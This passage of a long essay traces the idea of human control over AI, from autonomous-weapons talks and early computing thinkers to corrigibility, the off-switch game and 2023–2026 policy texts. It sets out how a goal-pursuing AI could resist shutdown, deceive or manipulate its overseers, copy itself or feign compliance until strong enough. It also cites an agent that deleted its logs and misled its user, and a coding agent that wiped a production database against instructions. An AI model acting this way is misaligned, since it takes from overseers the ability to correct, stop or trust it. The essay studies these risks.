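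More recent figures suggest that such reviews must cover large numbers of targets. In 2026 the US military used a chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, according to a Washington Post report summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). That is about one target every minute and a half. Many analysts can work at the same time, so the figure doesn't show how carefully anyone checked a given target, but it suggests that an army would need many reviewers to check them all properly.

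### The Geneva talks up to November 2026

CCW states set up a Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons in 2016. In 2023 they asked it to draft "elements of an instrument", leaving open whether the instrument would be binding. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text.

By December 2025 the group's working draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". ("LAWS" stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.) The phrase combined the American word "judgement" with the campaigners' "control". 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in a South Korean news weekly, reports that Pakistan had explained the difference that September. In Pakistan's account, judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, while control is the ability to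 act on that decision by starting an attack, stopping it or changing its target.

The draft specified much of what "meaningful" had left open. States would limit the types of target a weapon could attack on its own, and the area, duration and number of those attacks. They would make sure people could deactivate the weapon in time or it could disable itself, and would take steps against automation bias. Under one clause, which came close to the loss-of-control meaning, a weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning".

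States removed most of the detail in the final session, which ended on 4 September 2026. IANS, citing the Post, reports that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day. States deleted the requirements that weapons be predictable and reliable and that people review targets chosen by AI before an attack. According to 한겨레21's comparison with the June draft, they also removed the limit on the number of attacks, the clause on changes to the mission, and a ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit.

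Israel objected that the law of war requires a reasonable estimate of harm from the available information and doesn't require anyone to foresee a weapon's effects. The US considered the ban redundant because another clause already required lawful use. Turkey objected that nobody could expect absolute predictability from systems that learn, and Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for that. Pakistan's answer is convincing, since a weapon can be predictable enough for a commander to plan with and still make occasional mistakes. Before the session, the International Committee of the Red Cross had called the requirements on testing, predictability and reliability essential to making human control meaningful in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

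The order of the words also changed. The June draft had "human judgement and control", but in a United Nations transcript Turkey refers to "control and human judgment" in the adopted report. Portugal and Pakistan had opposed this order because "human" would then describe only the judgement, and a machine's control of itself might count as control. Turkey also stated for the record that the words create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct human control.

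The report does contain an agreed description of the weapons as systems that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026) that in a network of sensors, software and launchers, the parts that make up "the weapon" may change from one attack to the next. It would then be hard to say in advance what anyone is supposed to control.

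Despite the deletions, Human Rights Watch judged the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The CCW's 128 member states met in November to decide whether to start negotiations. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the US, Russia and others blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The states instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them. According to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), the Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a significant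 step forward, while campaigners called it the lowest common denominator.

National policies still differ widely. The US favours voluntary norms, and Russia says existing law is enough. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries led the call for a binding protocol. The Pentagon's directive, revised in 2023, still requires appropriate levels of human judgement, but President Trump ordered an update in June 2026 that had not appeared by late September.

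The events of 2026 weaken the case for keeping the phrase vague. Its vagueness kept states with opposing aims in the same talks for more than a decade and helped them produce a detailed draft. But once the draft specified what human control would require, several military powers objected to the details, so their earlier acceptance of the general idea had committed them to very little.

### The five questions answered

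1. *Who is the human?* It is a commander or operator in a military chain of command, and the state is responsible for the whole chain. Roff and Moyes add the people who design and test the weapon.
2. *What does that human control?* Article 36 wants control over each individual attack. Others apply the phrase to the weapon as a whole or to its selection of targets.
3. *When?* Control begins with design and testing and is most important when someone decides to launch. Whether anyone must be able to intervene after that is disputed.
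4. *What do the texts assume about the system?* They assume that it may be unpredictable, mistaken or too fast for people to follow. They don't expect it to deceive its operators or resist them, although the deleted clause on changes to the mission covered a weapon that departs from its orders.
5. *What counts as failure?* Control fails if a machine kills without a person having judged that attack, if the judgement was a formality, or if nobody can answer for the result.

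## Control as something a capable system could take away

The loan officer and the commander can lose control because of what people do, for instance when a bank allows two minutes per file or an army twenty seconds per target. The loss-of-control meaning adds the machine's own conduct as another cause. This meaning is older than the ethics guidelines, the campaign on autonomous weapons, and even the French data protection act of 1978. It came mostly from mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers, who started from what a capable machine might do rather than from anyone's right to a human decision.

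### Turing, Wiener and Good

Alan Turing, a British mathematician and founder of computer science, raised the problem on BBC radio in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951). He predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage, he concluded, people would have to "expect the machines to take control". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes another of his 1951 talks, which mentioned an obvious remedy, "turning off the power at strategic moments". Turing explained why machines might become more intelligent than people, but not why they would use that advantage to take control.

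Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, disputed the idea that people could always step in and change what a machine did. Many people believed this because they thought nothing could come out of a machine that its makers had not put in. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) gave the example of a checkers program that adjusted its strategy by studying past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the man who had programmed it.

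Wiener then argued that the power to stop a machine isn't enough, because the machine may finish its task long before anyone understands what it is doing. He compared its owners to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because they don't sense where their limbs are. In one of his examples, a factory's program maximises bottle output, and the owner goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that if people can't intervene in time, they had better be sure that the machine's purpose is the one they really want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

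The owner of Wiener's bottle factory lacks timely information, which Roff and Moyes would later require for control over weapons, but nothing in the factory resists him. Wiener also applied the argument to war, warning that a machine trained on war games with badly chosen rules might win on points while sacrificing the country's survival. His 1960 article therefore contained both the worry about weapons and the worry about machines with the wrong purpose, although that doesn't show that the later campaigners drew on it.

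Only one passage in Wiener's article comes close to describing a machine that takes control away from people. He wrote that slaveholders wanted slaves who were both intelligent and obedient, but that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He imagined a clever Greek slave who ended up directing his duller Roman master. The comparison is weaker than the rest of the article because a slave has interests of his own, and Wiener did not explain where a machine's interests would come from.

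I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, added an argument about speed. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, dates Good's description of this "intelligence explosion" to 1959 or earlier. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. But Good added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. If he was right, people might get only one chance to meet that condition, because machines would design all the later machines.

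### Why almost any goal gives a reason to avoid correction

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term "control problem" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, using it for the problem of how people could control a system far more capable than they are. He discussed limiting what the system can do and giving it aims that fit human values. In *A new control problem?*, Nyholm (2022) recognises both ideas in Elon Musk's 2021 presentation of a humanoid robot. Musk promised that the robot would be friendly, and also slow enough to run away from and weak enough to overpower.

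Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro also supplied what Turing and Wiener had left out, a reason why a machine might resist people without any hostility towards them. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, give a compact version of the argument. Applied to a far more capable version of the engineer's agent, it runs as follows:

1. The agent has a goal and chooses whatever action it predicts will achieve that goal best. Suppose the goal is to make as many tests pass as possible.
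2. If the engineer shuts the agent down, fewer tests will pass. By the standard of its goal, shutdown is a bad outcome. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.
3. If she gives it a new goal, such as writing readable code, fewer tests will pass as well. The agent judges this change by the goal it has now, so it counts as another bad outcome.
4. The agent may predict correctly that she never wanted it to switch off tests. This makes no difference, because its goal refers to tests and not to her intentions.
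5. If it can mislead her, disable the shutdown command or copy itself to another server at little cost, then it has a reason to do so.
6. While it is still too weak to succeed, the best plan may be to behave as she wishes until it is strong enough. Bostrom called this a "treacherous turn".

Staying switched on is useful for nearly every task, so a machine can have a reason to resist shutdown even if nobody programs it with a drive for self-preservation. This is a good reply to some researchers' earlier objection that such a drive would be necessary.

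However, the argument identifies an incentive to prevent the engineer's intervention only in agents that pursue a goal consistently, look far enough ahead to predict the intervention, and have some way of stopping it. A chess program meets only the first of these conditions, and Soares and colleagues agree that it is easy to make simple systems obey a shutdown button. Only experiments can show how closely a particular AI model resembles the kind of agent the argument describes.

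### What corrigibility asks for

Soares and colleagues call a system *corrigible* if it cooperates with what its creators see as a correction. They list four minimum requirements:

- The system tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to change it or turn it off.
- It doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least reports the fault.
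- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

The OECD's override clause and the EU group's stop button give people the power to override or stop a system. Corrigibility also requires the system to leave that power intact and sometimes to help maintain it.

Human control is hard to specify even for a single shutdown button. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for finishing its job, but there is a 50 percent chance that its programmers will press the button before it finishes. The programmers also award points for shutting down on request. The agent can give up 1 point to either trick them into leaving the button alone or alarm them so much that they are certain to press it.

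Suppose an agent earns 10 points for doing its job, there is an even chance that its programmers will press the shutdown button, and manipulating them carries a 1-point penalty. If shutdown earns 2 points, the agent can expect 6 points if it doesn't interfere (half of 10 plus half of 2), but 9 if it tricks the programmers into not pressing the button. If shutdown earns 20 points, it can expect 15 without interfering, but 19 if it frightens them into pressing the button. Neither trick raises its expected score if shutdown earns between 8 and 12 points. This range narrows as the penalty shrinks, and with no penalty, only a shutdown reward of exactly 10 points, the same as for the job, removes the reason for both tricks. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that too low a reward for shutdown gives an agent reason to prevent it, and too high a reward gives it reason to provoke it.

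An agent that values both outcomes equally has no reason to interfere with the button. But it also has no reason to repair a broken one, so it fails the requirement about safety measures. Another option is to penalize the agent for deception. Soares and colleagues reject this because the agent would still gain from misleading people and would have reason to look for ways to do so that the definition of "deception" doesn't cover. They compare it to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns the bread. They think developers should instead build systems with no incentive to resist, but none of the proposals they examined met all their conditions.

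*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) presents a safety layer for agents that maximise a given score, and supports it with a proof in a detailed model. Such a proof is harder to apply to current AI models, because training shapes their behaviour and nobody writes down a complete score for them to maximise. Nayebi (2026) still starts from the conditions set out in 2015. These conditions appeal partly because they could let developers make a system safe to correct without first specifying everything people value.

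The phrase "human control" also appears in this literature. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) presents corrigibility as one proposal for how people can stay in control of advanced AI. An ethics guideline could have the same title, but here the main problem for the overseer is that the system might inappropriately influence them.

### The off-switch game

Russell proposed a different design in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He compared the usual approach, in which people give a machine a fixed objective, to King Midas's wish that everything he touched would turn to gold. He argued that the machine should instead aim at what people want, remain uncertain about what that is, and learn about it from their behaviour. Three years earlier, Russell and three colleagues had tested the central idea in a simple mathematical model, the off-switch game.

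A robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once and bypass the human, for example by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by announcing the action and letting the human decide whether to allow it or press the switch. The robot aims to do what is best for the human, but it doesn't know what the action is worth to her.

Suppose the robot estimates that the action has a 60 percent chance of being worth +10 to her and a 40 percent chance of being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so switching itself off, which is worth 0, is better. But if she always judges correctly, she will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad. Deferring to her is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, which makes it the best option.

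Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*. She then allows a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*. Deferring to her is worth 6(1 − *e*) − 8*e*, or 6 − 14*e*, which is above zero as long as *e* is below about 0.43. If she is less reliable than that, the robot does better by switching itself off.

The result changes if the robot is more confident that the action is good:

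| Robot's estimate of the action | Act at once | Defer | When deferring stops being best | What the robot does then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of +10, 40% of −20 | −2 | 6 − 14*e* | *e* above about 0.43 | Switches itself off |
| 90% chance of +10, 10% of −20 | 7 | 9 − 11*e* | *e* above about 0.18 | Acts without her |
| Certain of +10 | 10 | 10 − 10*e* | Any *e* above 0 | Acts without her |

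Consider a human who is wrong one time in five. She has the same switch and the same skill in each case, yet only the least confident robot defers to her. The others have reason to bypass her, and they do so in order to serve her. The certain robot gains nothing by deferring even to a perfect judge. In this model, human control depends on the system's beliefs and aims as well as on the human's powers. ("Beliefs" here means the probabilities the system uses.)

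Hadfield-Menell and colleagues express the general result as Δ = E[π(*U*)*U*] − max(E[*U*], 0). *U* is the value of the action to the human, π(*U*) is the probability that she allows it, and E is the expected value. Δ is how much the robot gains by deferring to her instead of taking its next best option. They prove that if she judges perfectly, Δ is never negative, and that it is positive if the robot considers both a good and a bad result possible. Her decision then gives the robot useful information, which a random press of the switch would not.

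The model also shows why a robot should not always defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that takes a toddler to preschool, where a big red off switch would be a bad idea. Designers also cannot simply make a robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use. The researchers found that this loss of usefulness is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from.

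### What the game assumes

The fixed error rate in the example is a simplification. The original paper assumes that the human errs mostly when little is at stake and that the robot's uncertainty follows a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls such assumptions typically unrealistic and works out the robot's choice for any pattern of beliefs and errors. The idea that uncertainty can make deferring worthwhile doesn't depend on those details.

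This depends on the robot's aim. The game assumes that developers have already built a machine whose only purpose is to serve the human, which is much of what they would need to achieve. If the engineer's agent has the goal of making tests pass, it learns nothing relevant to that goal from her wish to stop it. Soares and colleagues had raised a version of this objection a year earlier. They imagined a machine that is uncertain about what satisfies people, but whose programmers wrongly defined satisfaction as a pleasant inner state. It might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it would not be uncertain about the definition itself.

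The robot's uncertainty may not last either. In the game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, find out more, and then decide for itself. As it learns, such a robot could move from the first row of the table towards the last. She loses little except the final say if its conclusions are correct, but if it has become confident in a mistake, she can no longer switch it off.

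The human must also be able to judge the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to players who may not see everything relevant. This matters for the engineer, who judges her agent partly by records it wrote itself. As she sees less, she will be wrong more often, and an honest agent will have less reason to defer to her. A dishonest agent could exploit what she can't see. Her competence and information therefore matter in this debate, as they do in the rules for loan officers, but they are not sufficient.

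These criticisms make the game less useful as a recipe for safe machines. It is still good evidence that having an off switch and a person with the authority to use it doesn't guarantee that people are in control.

The off-switch paper is also evidence on whether the idea of human control passed from one debate to another. It cites work in computer science and economics, an article by Russell, Turing's talk and public discussions of AI risk, but nothing about data protection or the law of war. Its one visible link to the weapons debate is the Future of Life Institute, which helped fund it and also funded Roff and Moyes's briefing paper that year.

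### Whether control is always good

Nyholm disagrees with most writers on loss of control, who assume that more control is better. He separates several aspects of control: whether a system follows a person's values or instructions, and whether that person understands it and can monitor it, intervene, and change or stop it. More control of one kind can make people less safe. For example, if a driverless car obeys every spoken order, a passenger can cause a crash by telling it to stop in the middle of a motorway.

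Nyholm also asks whether control can be right or wrong in itself. People admire self-control but condemn someone who tries to control another adult completely. If an AI system is an extension of its user's agency, control over it resembles self-control, and a military unit that keeps its AI under control deserves credit. But if a robot were a person, or represented one, losing control over it might be dangerous, while controlling it completely would be wrong or would symbolise something wrong. Nyholm doubts that robots will become persons and is more concerned with the symbolism. He recommends building humanoid robots only when there is a strong reason.

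The philosopher Daniela Vacek replied in 2023 that people should want limited yet considerable control over AI, as Chin and colleagues summarise her position. Complete control would defeat the purpose of a system that is meant to work by itself. Considerable control over another person is also not always wrong; parents and employers, for example, exercise it within the limits of their roles.

This reply works for most everyday uses of AI, but corrigibility requires more of a system than an employer may require of an employee. An employee can refuse an order or resign, whereas a corrigible system must accept shutdown and changes to its goals. If such a system were a person, its position would be closer to that of Wiener's slave than to an employee's. If it isn't a person, the objection is mainly symbolic and seems weak next to the danger of a capable system that nobody can correct.

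### The five questions answered

1. *Who is the human?* It is usually the programmers or whoever can press the switch. In the widest reading, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention, it is the whole human race.
2. *What does that human control?* The object is the system itself, including its goals and whether it keeps running. A single decision matters mainly as an occasion for correcting the system.
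3. *When?* People exercise control while the system runs, but they have to secure it during design, before the system is capable enough to prevent correction.
4. *What do the texts assume about the system?* They assume that it pursues goals, can predict what people will do, and may have ways to stop them. Wiener's bottle factory is an exception, because it is only too fast and has the wrong purpose.
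5. *What counts as failure?* Control fails if people can't stop or correct the system in time, even if a competent person with full authority has given the order.

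## How the two meanings met in policy texts, 2017 to 2026

Between 2017 and 2026 governments took up the worry that Turing and Wiener had raised, often in the vocabulary of the ethics guidelines. If they took the idea itself from those guidelines, their texts should contain some trace of it, such as a reused definition or argument. Drafters did reuse one another's wording, but the phrases that can be traced mostly came from people already worried about highly capable machines.

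### One list, four kinds of control

The 23 rules in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) came out of a conference on beneficial AI. Four of them use the word "control", each for something different. Under these rules, people should control the data they generate and "choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". Those who control highly advanced AI should respect the civic processes on which society depends, and systems that improve or copy themselves need "strict safety and control measures".

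Only the rule on delegating decisions has the title "Human Control". It appears under "Ethics and Values", while the rule on self-improving systems comes later, under "Longer-term Issues". The list also calls for a competent human authority to be able to audit a machine's part in court decisions, and for states to avoid an arms race in autonomous weapons. So in 2017 the list covered the concerns of data protection lawyers, arms control campaigners and people worried about runaway machines, but it did not connect them.

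Conn (2017) introduced the "Human Control" principle with everyday choices in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, an article for the same institute. Most people let a map application choose their route, and many would let a car drive them, but Conn asks whether they would let the car choose the destination. The bank's directors also had to decide what to delegate when they bought a scoring model. The engineer's problem is different because she had already delegated the task and the agent then did something else.

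The Asilomar list reached the ethics guidelines through the AI4People project, which the EU's expert group drew on for its 2018 draft. This is one documented path between the two debates, and it runs in an unexpected direction, from people worried about extreme risks to ethics guidelines. AI4People merged several lists, so it's hard to know how much of the EU draft goes back to Asilomar. A 2023 California resolution, recorded in the US legislation database LegiScan, also reproduced all 23 Asilomar principles.

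### The American order of October 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) gave four examples of abilities that could make a model dangerous enough to need special rules. The first three were helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, spreading personalised disinformation, and carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks. The fourth was "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation". The paper's 24 authors worked at universities, policy institutes and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They didn't know whether models would become deceptive, but thought it rash to dismiss the possibility.

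Three months later President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023). It defined a class of powerful "dual-use" models by three examples of dangerous tasks: helping non-experts with weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

These are three of Anderljung and colleagues' four examples, in the same order, with disinformation left out. The definition cites no source, so the match doesn't prove copying, but two groups of drafters would be unlikely to independently choose the phrases "human control", "through means of deception" and "obfuscation".

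The order's version adds "or oversight", so a model may qualify merely by hiding what it does from the people who review it. It also doesn't specify who does the evading. In the July paper the model evades control, whereas a model that "permits" evasion might also be one that a dishonest trader uses to hide from a regulator.

Elsewhere, the order uses "oversight" in its governance sense. A passage on civil rights calls for "careful oversight" and regulation to protect people from discrimination in areas such as hiring and housing. The order includes both the loan applicant's problem and the engineer's, several pages apart.

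In *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), a commentary published by the Washington think tank CNAS, the military analyst Paul Scharre called all three risks in the definition "somewhat speculative", though existing models had shown early signs of the abilities. He also noted that companies would have to report their safety tests to the government, but that the order didn't cover what would happen if the government found their precautions inadequate.

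According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after it was issued. But California's law on frontier models, passed that September, uses the order's threshold of computing power, 10²⁶ operations.

### Bletchley and a recital in EU law

Two days after Biden signed his order, the UK opened the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the EU agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). Its third paragraph has a list that could have come from an ethics guideline, including human rights, fairness, accountability, privacy and "appropriate human oversight". The fourth is about the risks of frontier models, which could come from deliberate misuse or from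 "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

The signatories kept the two meanings apart by calling one "oversight" and the other "control". They did not explain how the oversight in the first paragraph might help with the issues of control in the next.

The phrase about control then entered EU law in Recital 110 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, which lists risks that the most capable general-purpose models might create. The text on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page repeats the ten words just quoted from the Bletchley declaration exactly. EU legislators credited them to "international approaches", and the EU had itself signed the declaration. The recital also lists the danger of models copying themselves or training other models, which the Bletchley text doesn't mention.

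This is the clearest case of borrowing in the whole history, since the words are identical and the lawmakers acknowledged an outside source. But the borrowed phrase came from a summit on frontier AI, and it had the loss-of-control meaning from the start. It doesn't show that anyone turned an idea about answerable loan officers into an idea about runaway agents. (A recital explains a law's purpose and doesn't by itself create duties.)

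### Seoul gives oversight a second job

The next summit took place in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Its three agreed texts are in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). In one of them, ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative listed "meaningful human oversight" among the principles of AI safety, along with privacy and accountability. Three paragraphs later, they named a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight" as a possible severe risk. A model might evade oversight by getting round safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by copying and adapting itself without human approval.

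The Bletchley declaration listed "oversight" among ethical concerns. The Seoul ministerial statement also described it as something a dangerous model might evade. The same paragraph of the statement recommends "the capacity for meaningful human oversight" as one safeguard against misuse and misalignment, so ministers were relying on oversight to protect against models that might evade it.

Human oversight can still be a remedy even if a model tries to evade it, because better oversight makes evasion harder. But it works only if the overseers can detect what the model is doing, and the ministers didn't explain how they would. They agreed to gather more evidence and to work on thresholds for severe risk. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* called this the first time countries had agreed to develop such thresholds together.

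The Seoul texts also link directly to the older debate. Leaders of ten countries and the EU welcomed the "recently updated OECD AI principles", one of the main ethics documents, which had a new clause on overriding systems that misbehave.

### China, California and Britain

In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, China's government launched its Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for AI to remain under human control. It then signed the Bletchley Declaration. Chinese representatives attended the ministers' meeting in Seoul but didn't join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). China nevertheless addressed the more specific risk of loss of control in its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of 2025. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues,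 2026) identifies measuring and reducing that risk as an explicit component of this framework, the EU AI Act and California's law.

California's Senate Bill 53, which became law on 29 September 2025, brings the two meanings closer together than any of the earlier texts. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, reproduces it. The law requires large developers of frontier models to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

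- given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction;
- committed a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evaded "the control of its frontier developer or user".

In the second case nobody supervised the model, perhaps because its operator didn't bother to. In the third, people may have supervised the model carefully, but it evaded their control. California's lawmakers put these two failures of human control, the first in the governance sense and the second in the loss-of-control sense, in neighbouring clauses with the same threshold of harm.

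The law lists "loss of control" as a type of incident that developers must report within 15 days if it causes death or bodily injury, but it doesn't define the term. A state department is to review the law's definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" every year from 2027, but "loss of control" isn't among the terms to be reviewed.

The law also covers deception only narrowly. A developer must report a model that deceives it to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. The engineer's agent deleted its logs and misled her, but because she is a user rather than the developer, and nobody was hurt, the developer would have nothing to report. The wording suits lawmakers who want warning of disasters, but it excludes smaller cases of the same conduct that might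 reveal a problem early.

On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham appealed to other governments about human control of AI. "Humans must always retain control over AI systems," he said in a statement, published by the Prime Minister's Office as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He made the appeal because AI might come to build better AI with little or no human involvement, the process that Good had described and that the Asilomar list had included among its longer-term issues.

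Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree on four safeguards in 2027. The first is that AI should do what people want, and that "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in". This combines alignment, oversight and the power to intervene. The other three cover openness about risks, checks by independent experts, and keeping AI beneficial and out of the hands of bad actors. He also wants elected governments to shape AI's future, which would give the public a share in human control.

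According to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted human control "at every level" of AI development. He didn't say who should have that control at each level or what they should be able to do. A prime minister can hardly define these details in a speech, but the G20 will have to define them. The weapons talks showed how quickly agreement on the general idea can disappear once a draft includes the details.

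### Five definitions of loss of control

By 2025 officials and researchers had produced so many definitions of loss of control that researchers began to compare them. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben et al., 2025), published by the research organisation Apollo Research, quotes the definitions in the EU's code of practice, a US Senate bill and a statement that experts signed in Shanghai. The table compares these with SB 53 and the latest International AI Safety Report. Its last column applies each text to the engineer's agent, which she managed to shut down the same afternoon.

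| Text | What counts | Must control be hard to regain? | Would the engineer's agent count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 edition | Systems operate outside anyone's control | Yes, extremely costly or impossible | No |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, 2025 | People are "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | No | Probably, because she couldn't reliably direct it |
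| California's SB 53, 2025 | The law gives no definition, but lists loss of control as an incident if it causes death or injury | No | No, because nobody was hurt |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, US Senate, 2025 | Any of seven kinds of conduct, such as breaking instructions, pursuing unintended goals or subverting shutdown | No | Yes |
| Shanghai statement, 2025 | General-purpose systems operate "outside of anyone's control, posing catastrophic and existential risks" | Not stated | No |

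The Hawley-Blumenthal definition is by far the broadest. Read literally, it would include even the harmless coin-collecting agent, since that agent pursued a goal its designers hadn't intended. Such breadth may do little harm in a bill that would have the US Department of Energy assess how likely loss-of-control scenarios are, but it would make the definition a poor trigger for an emergency order.

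Stix and colleagues found three main differences among the definitions they reviewed, one of which is whether people can regain control. They mention a coding agent that wiped a company's production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. On their reading, the EU code's definition could cover such an event, but the safety report's could not, because people could easily take back control.

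Another difference is how capable the system must be. Some writers restrict the term to systems more intelligent than people, or even to superintelligence, while Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". The third difference is whether people lose control or oversight, since they can lose one and keep the other. The engineer might watch every step her agent takes but be unable to stop it, or she might have a working stop button but not know that she should press it.

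Another disagreement is over whether losing control of an AI system is a harm in itself. The *Playbook* and California's lawmakers look at the consequences, but *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* reports that some researchers consider the loss harmful whatever follows. That view fits the governance meaning fairly well, since the loan applicant has a complaint even if the score was accurate.

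### How the three degrees came about

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies to find out what researchers mean by loss of control. They kept passages that explained in causal detail how an AI system could bring about some outcome, and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official or expert definitions of the term. Only 12 of these were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage, and four of those 12 ended in human extinction.

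The classification uses cost as a stand-in for both severity and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). The border between "deviation" and "bounded" loss of control is about $1.4 billion. This is the inflation-adjusted value of the $1 billion threshold at which a 2011 US government assessment counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event. "Strict" loss of control means extinction, with a cost of around $550 trillion.

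The scale is logarithmic, so each tenfold rise in cost adds the same number of points:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The border of $1.4 billion corresponds to 62 points. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios would cost $30 billion, or about 71 points, so none falls into the lowest category. The wiped database and the engineer's agent belong under "Deviation", the only degree with real incidents to study, but the literature provided no concrete scenario for it.

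Another weakness of the graph, which Stix and colleagues acknowledge, is that both axes use the same cost estimate, because the scenarios rarely contained enough detail to estimate persistence separately. The grades therefore rank scenarios by cost and can't yet distinguish a brief catastrophe from a smaller harm that nobody can end. Stix and colleagues also left out the gradual disempowerment of humanity as too uncertain, which excludes much of passive loss of control. The three labels are still useful for discussing degrees of loss of control, as long as nobody treats the boundaries between them as measurements.

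Experimenters face a similar problem, because they can't safely produce the loss of control they want to measure. Huang and colleagues define loss of control much as the safety report does, as operation outside "effective human or automated control" that is very hard or impossible to reverse. But in their simulations, a model fails a test if it completes a harmful task and a second AI model, which reads the record afterwards, doesn't detect it. This is a failure of oversight, and the experimenters remain in control throughout. Such failures may be a good early warning, but their rate doesn't measure how often loss of control, as the paper defines it, occurs.

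### Who carried the words

Writers on AI often distinguish between "AI ethics" researchers, who mostly study harm from existing systems, such as discrimination in lending, and "AI safety" researchers, who mostly study how more capable systems could go wrong. Committees usually write the official texts, but some of the people and organisations behind the wording can be identified.

Around the time of the Bletchley summit, the British government launched the first AI Safety Institute, encouraged companies to publish safety policies, and announced a "State of the Science" report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to a ministerial statement on the UK Parliament website. In Seoul, governments agreed to share findings through such institutes and to use Bengio's report as a shared scientific basis. In November 2026 the British institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute,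 briefed Burnham on the risks that he then described to Parliament.

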